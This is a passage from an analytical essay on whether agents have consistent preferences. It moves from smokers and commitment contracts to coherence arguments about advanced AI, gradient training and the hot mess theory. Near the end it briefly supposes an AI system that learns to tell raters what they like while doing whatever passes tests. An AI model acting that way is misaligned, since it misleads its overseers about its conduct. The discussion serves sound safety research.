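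These are correlations, and they may partly reflect how favourably people see themselves. A man who gives himself the highest rating for cheerfulness as a son, a friend and a colleague is consistent, but he may be happy because he is cheerful. The World Database of Happiness, an archive of research findings, excludes Suh's 2002 article on the grounds that it used no valid measure of happiness. So the results give some reason to doubt that everyone needs a consistent identity, but they don't show how much less Koreans need one.

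### What genes leave unexplained

Natural selection may explain why a villager minds when his neighbours shun him, but not why they would shun him for a modest wedding in one village and for an extravagant one in the next. Genetic change also can't explain how a custom with unanimous support loses it within months, since the villagers have the same genes before and after.

Differences between countries are weaker evidence than Hong's experiment, because Americans and Indians differ in many ways at once. Hong's experiment assigned people to groups at random, so genetic differences between the groups can't explain its result.

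Culture can also spread ideals that reduce fitness. A gene that made all its carriers celibate would disappear with them, but a celibate teacher can pass on the ideal of celibacy to other people's children. The ideal will spread if each follower recruits more than one other in his lifetime. Genes that made people less receptive to such teachers could then spread, but that would take many generations, and teachers can win new converts in each one.

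## Could an inconsistent person be consistent underneath?

The villagers who paid for wedding feasts they hated looked inconsistent until we considered their fear of disapproval. We can try to defend almost anyone's consistency in the same way. Suppose a woman who smokes a pack a day tells her doctor, her sister and survey interviewers that she wants to quit, then buys cigarettes on the way home. At least four explanations fit what she says and does.

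| Account | What she wants | Why she says she wants to quit | Why she smokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | To smoke and be thought well of | People approve | She likes it |
| Self-control | To quit | It's true | The craving wins when cigarettes are within reach |
| Divided mind | One system wants to quit, another wants to smoke | The system that wants to quit does the talking | The other system moves her hand |
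| No settled preference | Nothing definite | The question makes her think of her lungs | Coffee makes her think of cigarettes |

Only the audience account makes her fully coherent. In *The Economics of Szasz* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan defends a version of it for alcohol and drugs. He argues that an alcoholic simply has an unusually strong preference for alcohol over things like a career or a stable family. Few alcoholics admit this, he says, because professing regret is an excellent way to avoid punishment. *Up in Smoke*, from the libertarian magazine Reason, suggests that many smokers likewise give pollsters the socially approved answer.

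The economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi favour the self-control account. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, they found that smokers react to tax rises that have become law but haven't yet taken effect, so smokers do look ahead. But they also underestimate how hard it is to quit and look for ways to control themselves.

A person can look ahead and still fail to do what she planned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each cigarette gives a smoker 6 units of pleasure at once and does 10 units of harm later, and that she gives everything after today half weight. For today's cigarette, she weighs 6 units of pleasure against 5 of harm, so she smokes it. For tomorrow's, the pleasure is halved too, to 3, so she sincerely wants to skip it. When tomorrow comes, the pleasure counts as 6 again and she smokes. She would give up as much as 2 units today to make tomorrow's cigarette impossible,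 whereas someone who just liked smoking would give up nothing.

A divided mind could produce the same behaviour. If one of her mental systems responds only to the next cigarette, it won't interfere with a plan that begins next month, so her other system can make such plans unopposed. This account resembles the explanation for why students priced one bet higher but chose the other, which was that they had no settled ranking to report.

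### A motive for every occasion

The smoker could still be sincere under the audience account. Kevin Simler, a software engineer, and Robin Hanson argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that people evolved to act on hidden motives. Hammond (2018), in *Book Review — The Elephant in the Brain*, describes their idea as an "introspective blind spot" for selfish motives that we easily see in others. The smoker might believe that she wants to quit, and that belief might make her doctor and her sister more patient with her while she goes on enjoying her cigarettes.

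If Simler and Hanson are right, much human incoherence is only apparent. The smoker has one stable set of aims, which includes both smoking and approval, but is mistaken about what those aims are.

But we can supply a hidden motive for anything she does. If she throws her cigarettes away, she wanted to show off her willpower. If she joins a clinic and never turns up, she wanted credit for joining. If she tells everyone she loves smoking, she wanted to seem defiant. Because this kind of explanation fits whatever she does, it can't predict what she will do. To make it testable, we would have to say beforehand whose approval she is after and what she would give up to get it.

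*A LONG review of Elephant in the Brain*, which Hanson quoted on his blog, criticizes the book for not defining self-deception or selfishness, and for confusing the reason a motive evolved with the motive itself. The smoker's wish to be healthy might have evolved partly because healthy people make attractive partners, but it would still be a wish to be healthy.

### Wanting and planning

Hidden motives are only one case of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate what an agent wants from how it turns wants into actions. They use three symbols:

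- π, the agent's policy, is what it does in every situation it could face.
- R, its reward function, is a number for each act in each situation, showing how much the agent wants it.
- p, its planner, is whatever turns wants into actions, including all the agent's biases and mistakes.

A pair of p and R explains the behaviour if p(R) = π. An observer who watched the smoker for ever, in every possible situation, would learn only π. But for any π and any R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π, because we can always choose one that ignores R and produces π. Such a planner is a poor explanation of anybody, but no observation contradicts it.

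A more interesting example uses a rational planner p, which picks the act with the highest value, and an anti-rational planner −p, which picks the act with the lowest. If we also reverse the sign of everything the agent wants, the two reversals cancel out:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

| Smoker | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking | Picks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with R | +1 | −1 | The highest value | Smokes |
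| Anti-rational, with −R | −1 | +1 | The lowest value | Smokes |

The rational smoker loves cigarettes and acts to get what she wants, while the anti-rational smoker hates them and always does what she hates. They would still behave identically if we hid their lighters, offered them money or put them on a long flight. Asking them what they want doesn't help either, because saying "I want to quit" is also behavior, and both planners can produce it.

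On the self-control account, a smoker pursues her goals competently at work and in the supermarket but acts against them when she smokes. This makes her anti-rational about smoking, though nobody believes that a smoker is anti-rational in everything she does.

In one sense, everybody is consistent underneath. If we give a reward of 1 to whatever the smoker does in each situation and 0 to everything else, she maximises that reward perfectly. This is as empty as defending a preference cycle by splitting outcomes without limit. We learn something from the claim that she has a consistent aim only if we restrict what the aim could be.

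An observer also doesn't know what the person believes. The smoker might care about her health but underestimate the risk because she remembers smokers who lived to ninety and forgets those who died earlier. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes that people tend to learn more from favourable feedback than from unfavourable, and asks whether an observer can identify such a bias from behaviour at all.

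### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. We might hope to dismiss the theory that the smoker is anti-rational on the same grounds.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the anti-rational explanation of the smoker is almost as simple as the rational one, because its program needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

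Worse, the simplest explanations are useless. One is that the smoker wants nothing and follows a fixed script. Another is that she wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she does. We can write either by adding a line or two to a description of her behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour.

A sensible explanation, such as "she wants to be healthy but gives in to cravings after meals", also has to specify which of her acts are mistakes and how bad each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. To describe that bias fully, we would have to say how strong it is in each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that this extra detail makes sensible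 explanations longer than the useless ones, though they don't prove it.

The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long, but they would have to know in advance which explanation was sensible.

A tie like this matters because what we think someone wants can affect how we treat them. A sister who thinks the smoker wants to smoke might buy her cigarettes as a present, while one who thinks she wants to quit might hide them. Both could predict her behaviour perfectly, but one of them would be harming her. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the result, points out that in physics, if two theories always make the same predictions, we can use either.

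### What we have to assume

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake.

Economists usually assume that people choose rationally. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods that use this assumption to infer people's preferences from their choices. Even then, several reward functions can fit the same choices, but the methods can still be useful. One application used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. It is fairly safe to assume that drivers are trying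 to get where they are going. But assuming that the smoker chooses rationally implies that she wants to smoke, which is the point in dispute.

Caplan distinguishes preferences from constraints. *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020), a reply by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates the distinction with a Ferrari. You might not buy one because you can't afford it or because you don't want it. Caplan's test is to imagine pointing a gun at someone. A paralysed man still can't walk at gunpoint, but an alcoholic can stop drinking, so Caplan infers that the alcoholic could have stopped all along and preferred not to.

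The smoker would put out her cigarette at gunpoint too. But so would the woman in the numerical example, who gives the future half weight, because being shot is an immediate harm far greater than 6 units. The test shows that the smoker can stop, but not whether she smokes because she likes it on balance or because she can't stick to a plan. Caplan allows that a model with several selves might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit.

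We might also look at how the smoker's brain reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and matches Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want to win money, and expect to because her cards are good. Or she may be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he has been betting confidently. Her action is the same in both cases, but the calculations behind it differ. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. We would still have to know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represented her chance of winning, and nobody has labelled the parts of the smoker's brain.

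A weaker assumption is that people don't pay to stop themselves from doing what they want to do. Some smokers do pay to stop themselves from smoking, so under this assumption they don't want to smoke.

### Smokers who bet against themselves

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account. It paid no interest, and customers couldn't withdraw anything for six months. They then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back, and if they failed, the bank gave it to charity.

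Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 72.5% had said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives and 17.8% had said they wanted to stop now. Only 83 (11%) signed up. They had to deposit at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and most later added more. By the end, they had deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income. Two thirds failed the test and lost their money.

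Someone who only wanted to smoke would have had no reason to open this account, except perhaps to please the person selling it. People might pay a dollar to end an awkward conversation in the street, but 550 pesos seems a lot for that. The audience explanation therefore fits most of these customers badly. The customers were also more likely than the refusers to have said they would really quit within six months (74% against 48%), so what smokers say about quitting isn't just noise or politeness.

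Some of the other 89% may never have meant what they said. But a smoker could sincerely want to quit and still distrust the bank, expect to fail, or think she could manage without a contract. Smokers are often wrong to think they can manage alone. In the comparison group, which received no special help, more than half said they would quit within six months. A year later, only 9–15% of the group passed a urine test, depending on how Giné and colleagues counted those who didn't take it.

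Smokers who received the offer were about 3 to 6 percentage points more likely to pass the test after a year. By then no money was at stake, and the testers gave at most a day or two's notice. If the smokers had only been trying to impress the bank, the effect should have disappeared. But in the largest group of participants, the researchers couldn't find about a third of the smokers for this test. Karlan was also president of a company that offers such contracts, as the article discloses.

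Some smokers may have signed the contract to look determined to other people. Most smokers offered the contract could have a collector visit them every week for deposits, and 11.9% of those signed up, compared with 4.3% of those who had to go to a bank branch. The visits may have attracted people who wanted to be seen trying to quit, but they were also convenient, and some smokers may have wanted somebody to monitor them. The comparison is also imperfect because everyone in the last and largest round of offers could have the visits.

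### Explanations without a strategy

The smoker's inconsistency may not serve any purpose. Thinking takes time and effort, so a person can't weigh every choice. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed the idea that many apparent biases come from making the best use of limited thinking. If weighing up a cigarette takes 2 units of effort and changes her decision one time in ten, saving her 10 units of harm when it does, then thinking saves her only 1 unit on average. That is less than the effort it takes, so she does better to light up out of habit.

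This explains why she smokes one cigarette better than it explains why she smokes for a year. A pack a day is 7,300 cigarettes a year, and one decision to quit would cover them all, so that decision would be worth a lot of thought. She seems to have done that thinking already, since she says she wants to quit. Limited attention could still explain why she fails to carry out her decision, if she reaches for the packet while thinking about something else.

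Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this approach can recover people's goals in general. We could perhaps redefine many biases as the best use of limited thinking in our ancestors' environments, but this would be extremely hard in practice. It would also assume that people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they clearly don't. For example, a woman who uses contraception isn't making a mistake about her own goals.

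Another possibility is noise. In a common model, people choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(βR), where β measures how reliably they pick the better one. If the smoker lights up on 90% of the occasions when she could, the odds are 9 to 1, and the model implies that

β × (R for smoking − R for not smoking) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

This is positive, so the model implies that she prefers to smoke. Noise can explain an occasional cigarette from someone who is trying to quit, but not a pack a day. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that when people make the same mistake repeatedly, a model that allows only for noise will represent the mistake as a preference.

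Some behavior may look random only because the observer is missing information. Rawat and Rust explain that economists often assume an agent sees more of its situation than the economist does. The smoker may smoke whenever she has argued with her boss, which would look random to someone who didn't know about the arguments.

She may also still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before finding out that she likes thrillers. Her early choices are a poor guide to her taste. The paper proves that if we assume only that a learner's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, an observer can discover at most which option is best for her, not how much better it is than the others. A smoker who has failed to quit three times might also be learning how to do it. Giné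 and colleagues note that even failed attempts seem to make eventual success more likely.

Mismatch explains why the craving exists. Our ancestors had no cigarettes for nearly all of their history, so natural selection had little chance to protect people from them. Nicotine acts on brain systems that evolved to make us repeat useful things such as eating. This explanation is compatible with the self-control and divided-mind accounts, but it competes with the idea that her inconsistency evolved because it was useful.

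### Telling strategy from weakness

With some modest assumptions, such as that she isn't anti-rational, experiments could help to separate these explanations.

| What we change | If her words serve an audience | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| An anonymous survey replaces the doctor's question | She is less likely to say she wants to quit | Her answer stays about the same, unless she has no settled preference |
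| People can check whether she is trying to quit | She makes fewer claims, or smokes where nobody can check | Her claims stay about the same |
| She can pay, in private, to limit her future smoking | She refuses | She may accept if she lacks self-control |
| A mistake becomes more costly | Little changes unless her reputation is at stake | She smokes less if the cause was noise or too little thought |
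| She has more time and fewer distractions | Little changes | She smokes less if the cause was limited attention |
| We put the same question in different words | Little changes if the audience is the same | Her answer changes if she has no settled preference |

The effect of higher stakes depends on when she would feel them. With the numbers used earlier, raising the later harm from 10 units to 11 makes her want to quit even more, but she still smokes, since 5.5 is less than 6. If the later harm stays at 10, an immediate fine of 1 unit would leave her indifferent between smoking and not smoking, and a slightly larger one would stop her.

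Hidden motives are harder to test than plain lying. If the smoker believes her own story, she may repeat it even in an anonymous survey, just as some people in the Munich experiment overrated themselves when they had nobody to persuade. Simler and Hanson could then say the belief evolved for an audience even though none is present. To test that, we would have to intervene before she formed the belief and change how useful it would be to her.

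An audience can also affect people who have nothing to hide. A doctor's question may remind the smoker of her lungs. A fairer comparison would give her two equally attentive listeners, say a nurse and a stranger smoking at the bus stop. If she told the nurse she wanted to quit and the stranger that she loved smoking, she might be telling each what they wanted to hear, or she might have no settled preference and be thinking of different things each time. To find out which, we could offer her the savings contract in private after each conversation. If she wanted to smoke all along, she should refuse both times, but if she had no settled preference, she might well sign after talking to the nurse and refuse after talking to the stranger.

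## Does selection for success make agents more coherent?

The smokers who opened a savings account knowing they would lose the money if they smoked were trying to make their choices fit one plan. Agents may also become more consistent because someone designs them that way, or because steadier rivals replace the less consistent ones. These are all examples of coherence pressure, which is any incentive or selective force that makes agents' choices more coherent.

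Some researchers expect this pressure to turn advanced AI systems into agents that consistently pursue a goal. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a cautious version of this view and names three routes by which the pressure could work:

- The agent notices that its preferences conflict and repairs them.
- The process that produces the agent, such as a designer or natural selection, favours coherence.
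- Coherent agents outcompete incoherent ones.

People have been exposed to all three for a very long time, and they are still incoherent.

### Why people haven't repaired themselves

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions for an incoherent agent to make itself coherent. The agent has to notice its incoherence, stand to lose enough from it to care, want to become coherent because of the loss, and be able to change its own preferences.

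People can fail at any of these. Tversky's students had cyclic preferences but were almost certain that they didn't. Hardly anyone meets a trader who runs a money pump, so the expected loss is usually small. Two of the students Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed heard exactly how they could lose money and still stood by both answers. Most of the smokers who bet they could quit lost their deposits.

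Most of the students in those interviews changed an answer, so people can correct their own inconsistencies. But they corrected only one pair of answers, with an experimenter pressing them, which is much less than making all their preferences consistent.

Grace gives the Allais paradox as an example of human stubbornness. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. We can turn the first pair of options into the second by taking an 89% chance of $1 million away from each option. Expected utility theory therefore requires people to choose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. This is a stricter standard than transitivity, and people often keep breaking it after someone explains it to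 them.

### Why selection and rivals haven't done it either

Natural selection could have made people coherent even if they couldn't do it themselves. Grace concedes that the selection pressure was evidently too weak to do this in hundreds of thousands of years. She doesn't think we can infer much about AI from this, since computers have quickly learned to do things that took biological and cultural evolution far longer. She also suggests that other forces may have worked against coherence in people, as they would have if hypocrisy helps social animals.

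Competition makes agents more coherent only if incoherence harms them. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue that there is little evidence that it does, or that people would fail to learn to avoid it where it did. They add that rules of behaviour can be adaptive and still imply incoherence.

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2010), in *Does consistency predict accuracy of beliefs?*, surveyed economists at a 2006 conference about a screening test for prostate cancer. Economists with inconsistent beliefs tended to be more accurate than average, while those with consistent beliefs were substantially less accurate. Beliefs counted as consistent if they obeyed Bayes' rule, which limits which beliefs about such a test can be true together. For example, the chance that a man with a positive result has cancer depends partly on how often men without cancer test positive.

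This can happen because a person can be consistently wrong. Berg and colleagues also found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to economic losses. But in the published version, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) report that men's beliefs about the test didn't explain whether they said they had taken it. Beliefs that people don't act on can't do them much harm, so the study is weak evidence about beliefs that they do act on. It also concerns beliefs rather than preferences.

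Some forms of incoherence get expensive quickly. Suppose a bank sells 0.90 euros for a dollar, 0.90 pounds for a euro, and $1.25 for a pound. Someone who starts with $1 million can change it into euros, then pounds, then back into dollars, and end up with $1,012,500. The bank will have to correct its prices or go out of business, because currency traders look for such opportunities all day, whereas nobody looks for similar inconsistencies in a person's preferences among fruit or holidays.

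### When inconsistency is worth keeping

An invented example shows how selection can fail to remove a costly inconsistency. In the evening, among friends, a man sincerely prefers lending his money to keeping it, so he promises a loan to whoever asks. By morning he prefers to keep the money, and he pays the borrower a small fee to release him from the promise. This leaves him poorer by the fee, and the next week he does it again.

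The fees cost him 6 units a year, but he gains 5 units of goodwill because his friends like his warmth in the evenings and only a few of them ever ask for a loan. This leaves him 1 unit down. He could become consistent by learning to think about the morning before he promises anything. He would then avoid the fees, but he would lose the goodwill and spend 4 units of effort a year, which would leave him 4 units down. Selection would therefore work against consistency, even though he is losing money by trading in a circle.

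In general, selection favours consistency only if

losses from exploitation > cost of repair + social benefits lost

In this case 6 is less than 4 + 5, so the inconsistency stays.

This helps to settle an argument about Hanson's theory that hypocrisy is the main reason for our large brains. A rival explanation for our inconsistency is that a mind is hard to integrate. Its systems evolved at different times for different jobs, and checking every belief and desire against every other would take far too long. If some of the resulting contradictions were socially useful, there would have been less pressure to remove them. On this account, hypocrisy helped to preserve divisions in the mind that already existed.

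The man's case shows that the two causes can together preserve an inconsistency that neither would preserve alone. If his promises won him no goodwill, repair would save him 6 units and use up 4, so it would be worthwhile. If repair took no effort, it would save him 6 units and lose him 5 of goodwill, so it would still be worthwhile. Because repair both takes effort and loses goodwill, he would lose 9 units to save 6, and the inconsistency survives.

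One argument for Hanson's view is that people's hypocrisy is too subtle and well aimed to be an accident. But people might become skilled hypocrites through the same general ability to learn that makes them skilled with computers, without any selection for hypocrisy.

Changing one or two of the man's numbers shows when coherence pressure is strong enough to matter.

| Situation | Losses from exploitation | Cost of repair plus goodwill lost | What selection favours |
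|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 | Staying inconsistent |
| Borrowers exploit him twice as often | 12 | 4 + 5 = 9 | Consistency |
| Repair is very cheap | 6 | 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 | Consistency |
| He has no audience to win over | 6 | 4 + 0 = 4 | Consistency |
| He has no audience, and borrowers exploit him half as often | 3 | 4 + 0 = 4 | Staying inconsistent |

So the pressure to be coherent is strongest when others often exploit inconsistencies, the inconsistencies are easy to fix, and there is nobody to mislead. People rarely face all three conditions at once, because those who could exploit us are often the people we want to impress. An animal that lives alone doesn't face all three either, because no one is there to run a money pump on it.

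The man might also find an easier defence, which is to avoid the people who exploit him most. Suppose two borrowers collect 5 of the 6 units in fees, their goodwill is worth nothing to him, and avoiding them takes 1 unit of effort. He then gains 5 units of goodwill and loses 1 in fees and 1 in effort, for a net gain of 3. He is as inconsistent as before, but he has little left to gain by changing. Pressure to avoid exploitation may therefore produce better judgement about whom to deal with instead of coherent preferences.

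### Safe trading with an incomplete ranking

The usual argument about AI assumes that no such defence would be enough. It relies on "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent risks choosing dominated options unless it maximises expected utility. An option is dominated if another is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, EJT reviewed the theorems people cite to show that agents who don't maximise expected utility are liable to choose dominated options, and found none that proves it. In the best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but the theorem doesn't mention dominated options. Other results show that an agent whose beliefs violate the rules of probability can accept bets that guarantee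 a loss, but these put no limits on its preferences. Money-pump arguments do concern preferences, but they rely on further assumptions about how the agent behaves.

EJT focuses on the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose you prefer neither a Fabergé egg nor your long-lost wedding album to the other. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. But you may well still have no preference, in which case your preferences are incomplete.

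A gap in your preferences seems to leave you open to exploitation. Suppose you own the egg and a dealer offers you the album for it. You accept, since you don't prefer the egg. He then offers you the egg back for the album and a dollar. You don't prefer keeping the album to having the egg and a dollar less, so you might accept again, and you would end up with the egg you started with and a dollar less.

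EJT's solution is never to choose an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. You turned down keeping both the egg and the dollar, so you refuse the egg without the dollar and keep the album. This never goes against your preferences, because you had no preference between the album and the egg without the dollar. The proof assumes that your definite preferences are transitive, that you know in advance which trades are coming, and that you can reason backwards from the last one.

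A reader of *There are no coherence theorems* replied that EJT would need a more compelling case against completeness, and against other ways of constructing such traps. But EJT needs only one workable way for an agent with gaps in its preferences to avoid the traps, and the rule seems to provide it. The rule requires the agent to remember what it has refused, which might be hard for a small brain but not for a computer.

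The rule is much less attractive to an agent with cyclic preferences. Partway round a money pump, the trader offers the agent something it likes better than what it now has but less than what it had at the start. Refusing, as the rule requires, stops the pump, but the agent has to turn down a trade it wants. So selection for success may penalise cycles while putting little pressure on agents to fill the gaps in their rankings.

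### Would a cyclic agent want to change?

An agent may not see even cyclical preferences as a problem. Grace says it isn't clear that, by its own standards, a truly incoherent creature should want to reform. AI Impacts notes that the agent might conclude that losing money is good, rather than that its preferences are faulty, since the loss results from several exchanges that were each good.

For example, someone might be willing to buy or sell an apple at either $1 or $2. A trader can sell him apples at $2 and buy them back at $1 until he has no money left. His own preferences make $1 as good as an apple and an apple as good as $2, so even if he objects that he wants to keep his money, it is hard to say what he has lost by their standard. He therefore has no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

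Real people usually avoid this difficulty because they hold some preferences more firmly than others. A person is probably much surer that she wants to keep her money than that she prefers a pear to a quince. When the two conflict, she gives up the weaker preference. Three of the students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews changed an answer only after hearing how the pump would take their money, which fits this explanation.

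An agent without such a firm preference might never repair itself. It could still become coherent by the other two routes, because neither a designer nor a rival needs its agreement.

### From coherence to goals

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that even a perfectly coherent agent needn't pursue goals in any ordinary sense. Any behaviour fits some ranking, as we saw with the smoker who might want to do exactly what she does. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches could be coherent if it valued precisely those twitches. If coherence is compatible with any behaviour, we can't conclude from an AI system's coherence that it will gather resources or resist interference.

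Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. She also argues that even when an outsider can explain an agent's behaviour as coherent, this doesn't remove the pressure on the agent to become more coherent, because that pressure depends on what is going on inside the agent. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happily chatting, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

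Another of her examples is an AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 a week by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. If the assistant wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, but weighs these differently each time, it has a reason to change. It may not have one if it simply enjoys accepting offers.

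This reply works only if the agent has something inside it that can reasonably be called preferences. Grace admits that the argument doesn't obviously apply to an agent that has only tendencies to behave in certain ways.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Grace suggests that the connection is waste. Suppose an agent will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it fixes this inconsistency, it is more likely to settle on a rate of about twelve than to acquire an unrelated goal, such as riding dolphins. Its aims stay much the same, but it wastes less in pursuing them, so it will look more goal-directed. This is plausible for small repairs, but Grace offers it as a guess. She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed,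 since nobody knows how strong the pressure toward goal-directedness is.

### Winning with the wrong goal

Even strong pressure towards coherent goals wouldn't make an agent pursue what it was selected for. Natural selection favours fitness, but few people try to maximise their number of descendants. They want food, friends, sex and respect, which tended to lead to descendants in the past. A person could pursue these with perfect coherence and have no children.

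Selection can even work against agents that aim directly at fitness. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example in which pairs of people fish in the same lake. If one makes an effort x and the other an effort y, the first person's fitness is

(10 − y/2)x − x²

The more one person fishes, the less the other gains from fishing. If both try to maximise their own fitness, each makes an effort of 4 and gets 16.

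Suppose a spiteful newcomer tries to maximise her own fitness minus half of her partner's. She makes an effort of about 4.52. Her partner, who knows her goal, cuts his own effort to about 3.87. She gets 16.02 and he gets 14.98. As long as spiteful people are rare, they do slightly better than everyone else, so spite spreads even though none of them is trying to maximise fitness.

But two spiteful people who share the lake get only 14.81 each. With these figures, spite stops spreading when about 13% of the population has it. The newcomer's advantage also depends on her partner recognising her spite and giving way to it. Alger reports that Heifetz and colleagues proved that, in a wide class of such games, a population of fitness-maximisers can be invaded if people can see each other's preferences.

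The spiteful fishers and the fitness-maximisers are equally coherent because, by assumption, every individual in the model can rank all the available options. Such models can therefore show which ranking spreads, but not that selection produces consistent rankings. To test that, modellers would have to include individuals with cyclic preferences, others who can exploit them, and a realistic fitness penalty for becoming consistent.

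### How training differs from natural selection

Developers train an AI system by changing its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In gradient training, a computer works out which small change to each parameter would improve the system's score, makes those changes, and repeats this many times. People disagree about how closely this process resembles evolution. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the difficulty of controlling advanced AI, lists the comparison among its main disagreements with more pessimistic writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky.

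| | Natural selection | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Offspring over a whole lifetime | Whatever developers score, such as one answer or one completed task |
| What changes | Genes, which affect how a brain grows and learns | The parameters that do the computing |
| Where changes come from | Chance mutations and new mixtures of genes | Calculated steps towards a better score |
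| Who compares words with deeds | Other people, when they can see both | A rater or test, if developers arrange it |

Gradient training can repair inconsistencies with much less effort than evolution. A mutation that connects two systems in the brain may disrupt several others, and even a helpful one takes many generations to spread. Training adjusts a model's parameters directly, and developers can copy the result. If finding a repair took 4,000 units of effort, that would be 0.004 units for each of a million copies. However, consistency might still require extra computation for every decision.

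But training corrects an inconsistency only if the inconsistency lowers the score. Suppose an AI shopping assistant recommends laptop A over B to one customer, B over C to another, and C over A to a third. If raters judge each conversation separately, all three recommendations may look sensible and get full marks. If the assistant buys and resells computers for one company, and its score is the money left at the end of the year, every circular trade will lower its score. We should therefore expect training on long tasks with a measured result to push agents toward coherence more than separate ratings of short answers do.

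Natural selection has an advantage over training in producing coherent agents because it acts on the combined effect of everything that influences reproduction, including losses that nobody notices. Developers can leave some of the relevant effects out when they train a system. However, they can also deliberately test for cycles in its preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and penalise them.

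Developers may also want to correct an AI system for reasons unrelated to its coherence. In one of Grace's examples, you refuse to buy a red ball for $13, but your AI buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. Its preferences may be coherent, since a ball on a Tuesday can count as a different outcome. You would still want to change them, because you and the AI together could have done better.

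A system trained to match human preferences will become more coherent only to the extent that those preferences are coherent. If it learned to imitate people who choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, it would repeat their contradiction. Raters who shared that contradiction might also give a more consistent system lower ratings.

Selection for success penalises a mismatch between words and deeds only when the judge sees both and compares them. A rater who reads only a system's statements will reward it for professing good standards, whatever it does elsewhere, and a test that checks only whether a program runs doesn't measure what the system said about it. People can sometimes compare what their neighbours say with what they do. Developers could do this far more often with a system, because they can record everything it does in training. If they don't,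 the system could learn to say what raters like and do what passes the tests, and its choices could still fit a single ranking in which both kinds of score count.

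## Are more capable language models more consistent?

If training puts strong pressure on AI systems to be coherent, the most capable systems should also be the most coherent. In a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein predicted the opposite. He observed that people seem to be the smartest animals on the planet, yet they sabotage themselves and keep changing their goals. He thought language models were no better. In his view, a model that misbehaved was usually doing something ill-conceived that a small change of wording might have altered, and was almost never pursuing some other goal.

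He argued that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a severe constraint that gets harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. If he is right, an advanced AI system is less likely to pursue the wrong goal relentlessly and more likely to cause something like an industrial accident.

### What fourteen scientists thought

Sohl-Dickstein tested his idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, famous people and organisations, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, which he described to them as how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour.

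Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. AI models also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this difference, because greater intelligence persists only in animals that use it to increase their fitness.

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot, and it is now mainly of historical interest. The scientists had similar backgrounds, and although they agreed about intelligence, they disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have mistaken behaviour they didn't understand for incoherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests, for example, that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but we understand less of what crows do. An animal with many goals can also look less single-minded than an anemone without undermining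 any of its goals.

### Splitting error into two parts

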